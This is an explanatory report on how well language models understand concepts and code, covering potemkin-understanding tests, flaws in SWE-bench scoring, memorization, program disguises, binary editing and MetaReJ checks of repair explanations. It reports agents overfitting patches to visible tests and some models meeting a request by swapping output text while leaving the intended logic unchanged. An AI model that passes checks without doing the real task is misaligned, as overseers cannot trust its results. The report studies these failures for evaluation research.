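Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that field. The other two fields had only one edit per model and concept. Claude 3.5's perfect editing score on biases, for example, is based on at most eleven edits.

### Models that disagree with themselves

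A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the person who thinks haikus follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or it may have no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven plus o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an instance of the concept. In their illustration, a model gives "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (near rhyme), then classifies the pair as not a slant rhyme. The incoherence score is the share of such contradictions, again doubled. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time.

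A second automated procedure started from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade both those answers and versions into which it had deliberately put a subtle error. In one case, a Claude model wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct because the two share great-great-grandparents, but the model graded it as wrong. Unexpected grades like this one made up about 31% of the total, or 0.62 after doubling.

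Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that every unexpected grade reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grading, while errors that a model makes and then approves go uncounted. The claim about unexpected grades seems too strong, because if a model tries to plant an error, fails, and then correctly approves the answer, the procedure counts a misunderstanding even though the model may have failed only at writing a convincing mistake.

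The researchers concluded that the failures reflect incoherence as well as incorrect understanding. The next table compares their measures for the seven models that took every test, with the doubling undone.

| Model | Failed edits | Contradicted its own examples | Unexpected grades for its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 | 36% | 9.5% | 41% |
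| DeepSeek-V3 | 36% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43% | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 52% | 6.5% | 41% |

The models that contradicted themselves most were the best editors, the opposite of what we would expect if incoherence caused the failed edits. Seven models are too few to read much into that. Still, DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself and failed about half its edits, so those failures must have another cause.

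The incoherence test may also have been too easy for some models, because their examples contained the answer. Stanford AIMS Lab shows a text by o3-mini whose last paragraph states that it is a non-example of strict dominance (when one strategy is better whatever the other players do), so o3-mini only had to read that paragraph to answer correctly. GPT-4o failed a similar item even though the text contained the answer, so difficult questions are unlikely to explain its high incoherence.

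### Do people fail in the same way?

The formal argument requires definitions to be keystones for people, but the study didn't test this, since it didn't give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. Education research gives some reason to doubt it. Pupils in Wertheimer's parallelogram class could reproduce a proof but not apply it to a new figure. If people can also define concepts they can't apply, then definitions aren't keystones, and the models' failures are not potemkins in the formal sense.

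Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that a student might have to apply the quadratic formula a few times before being credited with understanding it. They therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and checked how well the passing models did on ten further questions. Larger sets improved the results only modestly.

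This reply helps, but four yes-or-no questions are still a weak keystone. Someone guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, and a model with the average accuracy here, 72.5%, has a 28% chance. The benchmark also has only ten classification examples for each literary or game theory concept, so the simulation can't have used fourteen different ones. Without human results, we can't tell whether people who passed the larger sets would have done better on the further questions.

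The researchers also considered whether the tasks were simply too hard, and replied with examples of mistakes that, in their view, no human who understood the concept would make. "Old man" as a five-syllable line is a convincing example. A three-by-three game with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes is less convincing, since plenty of economics students would slip up on it. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the strong claim, saying that no human who can define an ABAB rhyme scheme would make the ABAB mistake. That may be true of the rhyme, but the overall error rates don't establish the general claim.

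The same book describes how models do worse when the correct output is an improbable piece of text, which might explain the poetry errors. "Old man" is a much more common phrase than "melancholy man", so a model might know the rule and still produce the familiar words. The book adds that people show similar effects to a much smaller degree, such as when they overlook a typo in a predictable sentence. Models trained to reason at length before answering do much better on such tasks, but the probability of the output still affects their accuracy.

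Some answer keys are also open to dispute. For the biases, three psychologists labelled each Reddit post and the majority decided, so a label can rest on a two-to-one vote. In one post, a woman is hurt that her husband won't try the cake she spent an evening finishing. The models had to add a line making it obvious that the IKEA effect, valuing something more because you made it, was absent. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a solve rate of 0% for this task. But the woman complains that her husband doesn't value her effort, and it isn't obvious that she overvalues the cake.

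Even the automatic scoring of games may contain mistakes. In the dating game, Gemini 2.0 gave both players +2 for dressing up, +5 for dressing down and −10 for a mismatch. These payoffs are symmetric, but the benchmark marks the answer incorrect. The scoring program may have failed to parse the answer because it was written as prose, although it accepted prose from GPT-4o.

Despite these objections, a correct definition was still little evidence of how well these models would use a concept. Because 94.2% of the definitions were correct, they could hardly distinguish a model that failed 29% of its edits from one that failed 52%, and they gave no indication that either model would fail so often. The stronger claim, that models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do, needs a comparison with humans.

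### Newer models and similar gaps

The rates are for models from early 2025 and before, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The closest recent test is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of worlds with different laws of physics. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so pushing twice the mass with the same force gives half the speed, and an object stops as soon as the pushing stops.

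The models had to work out the rules from everyday descriptions, write them in a usable form, apply them to new situations and review their own work. Each of these four stages ran in a fresh session that started from the model's earlier output. A full pass required success in the first three stages. The models fully passed 6 of 15 runs in the force-and-velocity world, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in "Decay World", which changed the laws in four areas of physics.

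These results are not comparable with the potemkin rates, because a model could fail by inferring the wrong rules. The errors in Decay World are more comparable. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often computed the wrong ratio, because they reverted to ordinary physics instead of applying the rules they had just written down. Reviewing didn't help much, since the model reported no error in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

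When a model got a mathematics exercise wrong, *CORE* (2025) asked it to describe the underlying concept, such as linear independence. In most cases the model recited the definition correctly, so a missing definition was usually not the cause of the failure. This doesn't show how often a model that knows a definition fails to use it, because *CORE* asked only after wrong answers.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context but were unreliable at judging definitions. They had trouble noticing that a definition was incomplete, and they rejected some correct definitions because they made false connections between concepts. A model that writes a good definition may therefore fail to recognize a bad one, which is another reason not to conclude much from a single definition.

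The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested had learned the concepts during their original training, where nobody could observe the learning. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) instead adds new facts to models through further training and tests them along the way. The models could recite the facts almost perfectly after a few passes through the data. Accuracy on questions that required chaining facts together took much longer to improve, and it never rose above 61% when the training adjusted all of a model's weights. Using larger models did not remove the gap, and adding more facts tended to widen it.

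## Bug-fixing benchmarks and what a passing patch shows

For several years, the standard test of AI systems that write software has been a modification test. In SWE-bench, published in 2023, a model repairs a real fault in a real program, and testers then run the repaired program. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, call SWE-bench the de facto standard for measuring "real-world" coding ability. Running the program also lets testers check whether the rest of it still works, a check that the scoring of the haiku and game theory edits did not include.

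### From a bug report to a score

The raw material comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user reports a fault, or asks for a feature, in a message called an issue. A developer then writes a change to the code, usually with new tests, and submits both for review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench turns this history into a test:

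1. The testers take a resolved issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects and restore the project's code to its state before the fix.
2. They give the model the issue and the old code, but not the tests or the developers' fix.
3. The model produces a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add. Many models now work as agents, meaning that they can search the files, run the program and revise the patch before submitting it.
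4. The testers apply the patch and run two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code and should continue to pass.
5. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The second set is meant to catch damage to the rest of the program, but its coverage is limited. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the testers run only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix, so a patch can break something that a different file would have tested. The score also doesn't depend on the model's explanation of the bug, so a patch can pass even if that explanation is wrong.

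The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, the version companies usually reported scores on. Almost half its tasks (46%) come from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

### One task, worked through

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task that shows how the scoring works and how it can go wrong. Django can start a command-line program for working with a PostgreSQL database. The task, django-10973, was to start that program in a new way, using the Python function `subprocess.run` and passing the password in PGPASSWORD, an environment variable (a named setting that one program hands to another).

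`subprocess.run` accepts only text in environment variables. The developers' fix therefore stores `str(passwd)`, which converts the password to text. A patch by the agent that led the SWE-bench Verified rankings at the time stores plain `passwd`. The hidden test supplied the password "secret" and checked that PGPASSWORD contained "secret", so both versions passed. They differ only if somebody's settings file contains a number, such as the 12345 added here for illustration:

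| Password in the settings | Developers' fix | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|
| "secret" (text) | Passes on "secret" | Passes on "secret" |
| 12345 (number) | Passes on "12345" | Stops with an error |

Yu and colleagues added a test with passwords that are not text. Twenty-five patches that had passed the original tests then failed.

This is a fairly mild fault. The request, at least as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numbers, and the agent's patch works for everyone whose password is stored as text. A programmer who left out the conversion might understand the task but not know this detail of `subprocess.run`, or might not expect anyone to store a password as a number. Still, the original test could not distinguish a programmer who had considered numeric passwords from one who hadn't.

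### When the tests are too weak

A plausible patch is one that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. Plausible but wrong patches were a problem before language models, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a decade of research on them. In one early setup, programs automatically repaired the software that runs the PHP programming language, and the repaired software then helped to judge its own tests. One of the early studies in the review found that novice programmers also write plausible but wrong patches.

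Testers can look for wrong patches by running more tests. The study that pointed out the limited test files, by Wu and colleagues, examined 877 plausible patches from three AI systems on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed. They also generated inputs that made 260 of the patches behave differently from the developers' fixes. Such a difference is not necessarily an error, because the issue may leave the behaviour open. People inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

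Yu and colleagues used a more aggressive method. They had a language model write tests for the code that a fix affects. Then they had it mutate the developers' fix to find wrong versions that still passed, and write more tests to catch them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests, and 2,184 failed, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

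Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, which is a bit strong. They found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests. Without these 53 tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, so almost a quarter of the total depends on the corrections being right. Their closer look at 100 rejected patches suggests that most of the errors are real. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

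Agents can also overfit to tests they can see. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 tasks and could check them against tests written by another AI system. Among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches, 229 passed these visible tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests. After the model revised its patches using the visible results, 251 passed the visible tests, but 64 of those failed the hidden ones. Revision therefore increased the number of patches that passed the visible tests by 22, but the number that passed both sets by only 8. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 9.

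### When the tests are too strict

Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that names the function differently would fail. In another, the tests cover three issues that the developers fixed at once, but the model sees only one of them.

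The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks its model had trouble with, but it still amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the 500. Failing one of these tasks is hardly evidence of poor understanding, and passing one raises the question of how the model knew what to write.

### When the fix was in the training data

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. The model used information about Django's later history that was not in the old code.

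To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks for up to 15 rounds each. All three could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions in detail. Given only a task's number, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the fix for a bug in Django's username check. The old check used a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python allows a username to end with a line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which doesn't allow one. A person who makes that change probably understands the difference, but a model could reproduce the line from memory without understanding it.

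Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured recall across SWE-bench Verified. Human experts gave each model a task's number and a few fragments of the issue, then revealed more of the issue round by round without showing the code. Every model they tested gave specific information it had not received on more than 65% of tasks. That figure includes naming the right file, which someone who knows Django well could often do without having seen the fix. The models recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of tasks, which is harder to explain without memory.

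### When the issue gives the answer away

Programmers who report a bug have often diagnosed it already, and a helpful report includes the diagnosis. This helps the developers but makes the report less useful for testing whether a model understands the code. One Django issue is titled "`ModelBackend.authenticate()` shouldn't make a database query when username is None" (None is Python's word for a missing value). The fix adds two lines that make the function stop early if the username or the password is None. The title already gives the function and half of the condition, so the model only has to add the other half and put the lines in a sensible place.

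A harder version would give only the symptom, for example that the site queries its database when a login request contains no username. The model would then have to trace the query back to its cause. We can't tell from OpenAI's audits how many tasks have this weakness, because OpenAI checked for descriptions that reveal too little or mislead, not for ones that reveal too much. Rewording an issue doesn't remove the weakness. When Chen and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the issues while keeping their requirements, two models' scores stayed the same and a third's fell by two percentage points.

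### What became of SWE-bench Verified

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it, saying that they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where tasks require larger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files. The leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

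That second audit found many of the same problems in SWE-bench Pro. A review by AI agents and a researcher marked 200 of the tasks (27%) as broken, while human engineers marked 249 (34%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Yu and colleagues had already tried their stronger tests on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Agents' scores fell by 16.5 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 14.6 points they fell on SWE-bench Verified, so the harder benchmark was no better at catching wrong patches.

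The best model's score of 80.3% is surprisingly high given the audit's findings. Some of the broken tasks have overly lenient tests, which help a model, but most of the others have overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions. A model that passed every sound task and every lenient one, but none of the rest, would score about 77% by the first review and about 75% by the engineers' labels. The best model beat both figures, so it must have passed some tasks the reviewers considered unfair. It may have guessed the missing details or remembered them, or the reviewers may have been too harsh. OpenAI found less memorization than on SWE-bench Verified, though, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

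Another response is to keep collecting new issues, as the SWE-rebench project does. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, which are newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them, compared with 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks may simply be harder, so the difference does not measure memorization.

Shibaev and colleagues tested whether training for SWE-bench carries over to other work. They gave models that other groups had trained on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style issues three kinds of task in Django's code: writing a missing function, completing a half-written one and repairing a corrupted one. The training generally brought no improvement, although Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. A higher score after such training may therefore reflect a better grasp of the test's format and routine, with little gain in knowledge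 of how Django works.

### Disguising the program

Testers can check for memorization by changing how a program looks without changing what it does, for example by renaming its variables. Someone who understands a fault should still be able to fix it after such a change, although it might take longer.

Chen and colleagues disguised the SWE-bench Verified tasks in four ways. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, functions and variables, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the fault in a different style. They renamed consistently, so if Django's "QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite", "Query" became "Ledger" everywhere else too. They kept a reordered or rewritten version only if it passed the tests the original code passed and still failed the tests for the fault. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

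| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization) | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. By itself, it lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points in the three models tested on each disguise separately. It also made the agents search much longer. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, but produced the same patch.

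Renaming can lower a model's score even if it hasn't memorized the answers. A reader can infer something about what the code does from "QuerySet" but not from "LedgerSuite", so a good programmer new to Django would probably slow down too. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by disguising the 110 new SWE-rebench tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3%. But this is a small test, because that score represents only 19 solved tasks, and a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The number of steps the agent took is better evidence. It rose by 76% on the SWE-bench Verified tasks and by only 8% on the new ones, which suggests that the agent had been finding its way around the older projects partly from memory.

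Even so, the models kept 75% to 92% of their original scores. Familiar names and layouts can't explain most of their success, though a model may have memorized the idea behind a fix and still recognize where it applies.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Java programs. The study applied natural-looking changes to an old and widely used collection of bugs. Success rates fell for all seven models, by between 4.1% (GPT-4o) and 16% (Llama 3.1). The size of the fall was related to how predictable the original code was to the model, and high predictability is a common sign that code was in the training data. The effects were smaller on a newer collection.

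Models can also depend on names in programs they haven't memorized. *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) tested five small, older models on short Java functions with bugs planted by people, chosen partly because models were less likely to have seen them. Renaming one local variable, such as from "temp" to "count", reduced the number of successful repairs by 50% to 57%, though even the best model repaired only a quarter of the programs before the renaming. Renaming one of a function's inputs made little difference to the same models, and nobody has explained why the two kinds of name have such different effects.

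### Finding the fault without fixing it

Repairing a program usually requires finding the faulty line first. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, tested ten models on this step alone. They planted simple mutations in about 1,300 Python and Java programs and asked for the line at fault. Whenever a model found it, they changed the program in ways that don't affect its behaviour and asked again. The changes included misleading comments and variable names, and "dead" code that never runs. In 78% of these cases, the model no longer found the fault.

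One of the programs places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The planted mutation made one check stop a row early, so on a four-row board it would miss a queen in the bottom row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the faulty line in the original program, but chose a different line after the researchers gave the main function and the board misleading names and added a comment describing the check as a count of the queens.

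The 78% probably exaggerates how much the models depended on appearances. They had found between 4% and 83% of the faults the first time, depending on the model and the type of fault, and some of those successes must have been lucky guesses. A model that had guessed would often fail the second time even if the program hadn't changed. Misleading comments would confuse many people too. Dead code is a fairer test, since a reader who follows what the program does can ignore it. It did more harm than the misleading comments or names, and after it was added the models found only about 20% of the faults again. The position of the fault also mattered. Of the faults that models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. A fault isn't harder to understand because it comes later, so the failures may partly come from reading long programs inattentively rather than from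 misunderstanding the code.

### Editing a program without its source code

Programmers normally change a program by editing its source code, the text written in a programming language. A compiler then translates that text into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (November 2026), Chacón Sartori asked models to change the executable directly. An executable lacks most of the names and comments that models might rely on in source code. Finding the right place to edit also becomes a large part of the task, as it is when someone repairs a neural network by editing its weights.

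The model received each executable, a file of about 1,500 bytes (groups of eight bits), as a string of zeros and ones, along with a request of one or two sentences. It had one attempt, without tools, to state which bytes to replace and with what. Between 5 and 8 hidden tests then checked the new behaviour and the behaviour that should have stayed the same. Chacón Sartori generated all 100 tasks for the study, so no model could have seen the answers in training.

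The prompt had ten versions. Each gave one of five levels of source information: none, a list of declarations, an outdated version of the source code, the current version, or the exact change a programmer would make to the source. Each level was tested with and without a disassembler listing, which translates the bits into readable instructions and shows each instruction's location. Six models, 100 tasks and ten versions make 6,000 runs.

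With only the bits, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98% of its runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 48%. The listing raised DeepSeek's result to 98%. The other four models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B, Nemotron-3 Super and MiniMax-M3) solved between 5% and 18% with the bits alone and between 18% and 38% with the listing.

The tasks required three kinds of change. A value change might replace a threshold of 56 with 84. A decision change might turn "less than" into "greater than", sometimes by changing a single byte. An inserted-logic change adds something the program lacked, such as a check that prevents division by zero, which takes 49 bytes in the compiler's version. Some value and decision changes affect only stored text or tables, not instructions, so they have their own row in the next table. That table shows the share of runs solved by the four weaker models combined, first with only the bits and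 then with the listing.

| Kind of change | Four weaker models | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text or tables only | 63%, then 75% | 96%, then 99% | 100%, then 100% |
| Value in an instruction | 3%, then 31% | 30%, then 96% | 99%, then 100% |
| Decision in an instruction | 5%, then 28% | 46%, then 99% | 100%, then 99% |
| Inserted logic | 0.1%, then 3% | 38%, then 98% | 95%, then 100% |

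Inserting logic was by far the hardest kind of change for the four weaker models, even when they could read the instructions. It isn't clear that the added logic caused the difficulty, because these changes also involve the most bytes, and the weaker models also did worse on value changes that needed more bytes. DeepSeek doesn't fit the pattern, since with only the bits it succeeded slightly more often at inserting logic than at changing values in instructions.

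### Where the edits failed

Of the 6,000 runs, 3,519 failed, and most of these never reached the tests. The model ran out of space for its answer, gave no edit, or gave one that the testers couldn't apply. Only 548 runs produced a working edit and then failed a test. Chacón Sartori sorted these by the first step that had gone wrong:

- In 219 runs the model changed the wrong place.
- In 292 it found the right place but wrote the wrong change.
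- In 37 the new behaviour worked but something else broke.

The last number understates how often edits broke the rest of the program, because a run counted as breaking it only if it had got the first two steps right. Old behaviour broke in more than half of the 548 runs, usually alongside another mistake. The listing changed which step went wrong. With only the bits, gpt-oss-120b failed the tests 103 times, and 90 of those edits were in the wrong place. With the listing, its most common test failure was a wrong change in the right place.

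Some failures had little to do with understanding the program. The listing prints the bytes of each instruction in the opposite order to the file, and models often copied them in the printed order. This happened in 228 of the runs with a listing, and the testers could not apply the edits. Across all runs, 65 edits of this kind would have passed with the bytes reversed.

The four weaker models showed no detectable benefit from any of the source-code information, even when it included the exact change. They had trouble carrying out the change, so an issue that reveals the answer helps only a model that can already write the fix.

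Some passing edits also met the request in an unexpected way. One group of tasks asked for a test to be reversed, so that the program would print its first message where it used to print its second. Several models left the test alone and swapped the two messages. The program then behaves as requested, but the test hasn't changed, and a later edit that relied on it could go wrong. Given only the bits, gpt-oss-120b solved 26 runs on tasks that called for a change to instructions, but in 20 of them it changed no instruction. Editing the text was easier for a model that could find text in the file but had trouble reading its instructions.

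Claude Opus 5.5 rarely needed such a route. In about half of its successful edits to instructions, it changed fewer bytes than the compiler would have, so it wasn't just reproducing standard compiler output. But the programs were tiny and each task corresponded to changing one line of source code, so the results don't show that the model could edit the executable of a large application.

Eight of Claude's 11 failures came from similar tasks. In one, a program that rejects numbers above 65 must also reject numbers below 16. A compiler can do both with one comparison, by subtracting 16 and checking whether the result is greater than 49. For 70 the result is 54, so the program rejects it. For 10 the result is −6, which the program rejects only if the comparison is "unsigned", meaning that it treats −6 as 4,294,967,290. Claude wrote the subtraction and the new limit correctly but kept the original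 signed comparison, which differs from the unsigned one by a single bit, so the edited program would still accept 10.

Chacón Sartori repeated the ten prompts from this group that included neither source code nor a listing, until each had six attempts. Claude succeeded in 17 of the 60 attempts and made the same mistake in all 43 failures. Eight of the ten prompts produced both successes and failures. With the listing, Claude solved all of these tasks. It evidently could choose the right comparison but often didn't when it had to work from the bits. A single attempt at each task would not have revealed this.

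## Checking a model's explanation of its own fix by changing the bug

Benchmark tests don't check a model's explanation of its fix, but many repair systems show one to developers, so someone has to check it. For *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,756 such explanations and had two reviewers read each one, which took 178 hours in total. They also propose an automatic check, MetaReJ, which they compare to an oral examination. It changes the buggy program and tests whether the model's explanation of the bug changes accordingly.

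### Two rules for a consistent model

MetaReJ is a form of metamorphic testing, a way of testing software when nobody knows the right output. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. In the free-fall formula, for example, doubling the time should quadruple the distance. If a program gives 20 metres for one time and 60 metres for twice that time, the tester knows it is wrong without knowing either correct answer. But a program that uses the Moon's gravity for a fall on Earth would pass this check.

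In MetaReJ, the input is a buggy program and the output is the model's account of how to fix it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software makes variants of the buggy program. Some look different but behave the same, bug included, for instance because a "for" loop has become a "while" loop. Others behave differently, for instance because "<" has become "<=".
2. The testers run the variants. A variant that is supposed to keep the bug must fail the same tests as the original, and one that is supposed to change it must fail different tests. From those that qualify, the software picks five of each sort, choosing them to be as varied as possible.
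3. The model sees the original program, its own patch and one variant, and explains how to fix the variant. This happens for all ten variants.
4. The model then says whether each of these ten explanations applies to the original program. It can answer yes, no or not sure.

If a model is consistent, its explanation of how to fix a variant should also apply to the original when the two have the same bug, and should not apply when the bugs differ. Each answer that breaks this rule counts as 1 and each "not sure" as 0.5, and the total divided by ten is the violation score. MetaReJ flags the model's original explanation as wrong if the score is above 0.5. Three violations and one "not sure" give 0.35, so MetaReJ would not flag the explanation. Even a model that answered yes every time would avoid a flag, because it would break the rule only for the five variants with a different bug and score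 exactly 0.5.

The method assumes that recognizing a suitable explanation is no harder than producing one, so a model with a correct explanation should seldom break the rules. The results here mostly fit that assumption, with violation scores averaging 0.10 for correct explanations and 0.73 for wrong ones. The assumption isn't safe in general, because a model in the study of potemkin understanding rejected its own correct answer.

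### A patch that passes every test and is still wrong

The main example is JacksonCore-8, a bug in a Java library that handles text data. A function should return the text held in a buffer. When the text is stored as a single segment, the function returns that segment without checking that it exists, so it sometimes returns null (Java's word for a missing value).

Two repair systems tried to fix this bug. ReInFix explained that the segment could be null and added a null check, which is correct. ThinkRepair explained that the function shouldn't return the current segment in the single-segment case, but it should return that segment whenever it exists. ThinkRepair's patch passed all the available tests but was wrong, and the explanation shows the mistaken idea behind the patch.

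Nguyen Tung and colleagues show one variant of each sort. The first rewrites the function with nested "if" statements and keeps the bug. ThinkRepair gave essentially the same explanation as before, but then said it did not apply to the original program. The second changes a "≥ 0" earlier in the function to "> 0". ThinkRepair gave a different explanation for this variant and said that explanation did apply to the original. ThinkRepair therefore broke both rules and got a violation score of 1, while ReInFix followed both and got 0.

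The second rule is not clear-cut. Changing "≥" to ">" adds a fault but leaves the missing null check in place, so a thorough explanation of the variant would mention both faults. Part of that explanation would also apply to the original, so "yes" would be a defensible answer.

A developer who knew that returning the segment was correct could have rejected ThinkRepair's patch after reading its explanation. Some evidence suggests that explanations help developers judge patches. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), 20 students and professional developers judged patches with and without an AI-generated explanation. They were more accurate with the explanation on five of six real bugs, but less accurate on one artificial bug because some of them accepted the explanation's reasoning without much scrutiny.

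### How well the check worked

The reviewers judged 1,217 of the 1,756 explanations (69.3%) to be wrong. That share is very high, but the models are old. ReInFix used GPT-4o, while ThinkRepair and the third system, MORepair, used CodeLlama 13B. The collection also includes explanations of failed repairs, so the figure isn't the error rate for explanations of patches that work.

Averaged over the three systems, MetaReJ had a precision of 0.92, meaning that 92% of the explanations it flagged were wrong. Its recall was 0.64, meaning that it flagged 64% of the wrong explanations. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the flags match the reviewers' labels, from −1 (always the opposite) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). MetaReJ's average MCC was 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale.

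The next table gives each system's results. The last column was calculated for this report from recall and the share of correct explanations that MetaReJ left alone.

| System | Wrong explanations | Precision | Recall | MCC | Wrong among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 377 of 431 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 72% |
| ReInFix | 406 of 711 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 42% |
| MORepair | 434 of 614 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 50% |

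Flagging explanations at random would already have given a precision of about 0.69, which makes 0.92 less impressive. (MORepair's 0.91 also looks a little too high, since the other figures for that system imply about 0.86.) Still, a flag is good evidence that something is wrong. But across all three systems, about half of the explanations that MetaReJ didn't flag were also wrong, so a developer couldn't rely on them.

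The MCC is useful because a detector can get good precision and recall by flagging nearly everything. DrHall, an earlier method that asks the model whether its statement is untrue, did this with ThinkRepair. Its precision was 0.87 and its recall was 0.98, but its MCC was −0.06.

SelfCheckGPT, which repeats the question and compares the answers, reached an MCC of only 0.05 to 0.17, so changing the program works better than asking again. Both sorts of variant were necessary. When the software picked variants at random instead of aiming for variety, the MCC for ThinkRepair fell from 0.34 to 0.04.

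### When the patch and the explanation disagree

Nguyen Tung and colleagues don't report how many wrong explanations came with correct patches, or the reverse. MetaReJ couldn't supply those counts because its questions include the model's patch but not its original explanation. A right and a wrong explanation of the same patch would get the same score.

Other studies offer partial evidence. In *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs*, Yoshida, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to repair 18 buggy quantum programs, giving it varying amounts of information. With the least information, it repaired 14 programs and explained the cause correctly for 14. With the most, including the effects of mutations planted in the program, it repaired 17 but explained the cause correctly for only 12 and the change for only 7. A repair counted if any of five attempts passed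 the tests, while the judges assessed only the first explanation. Even so, GPT-5 must have repaired at least five programs for which its first explanation got the cause wrong, whether in that attempt or a later one. The scores for explaining the change are probably too low, because the judges compared explanations with the developers' fix, and GPT-5 may have found a different one that worked.

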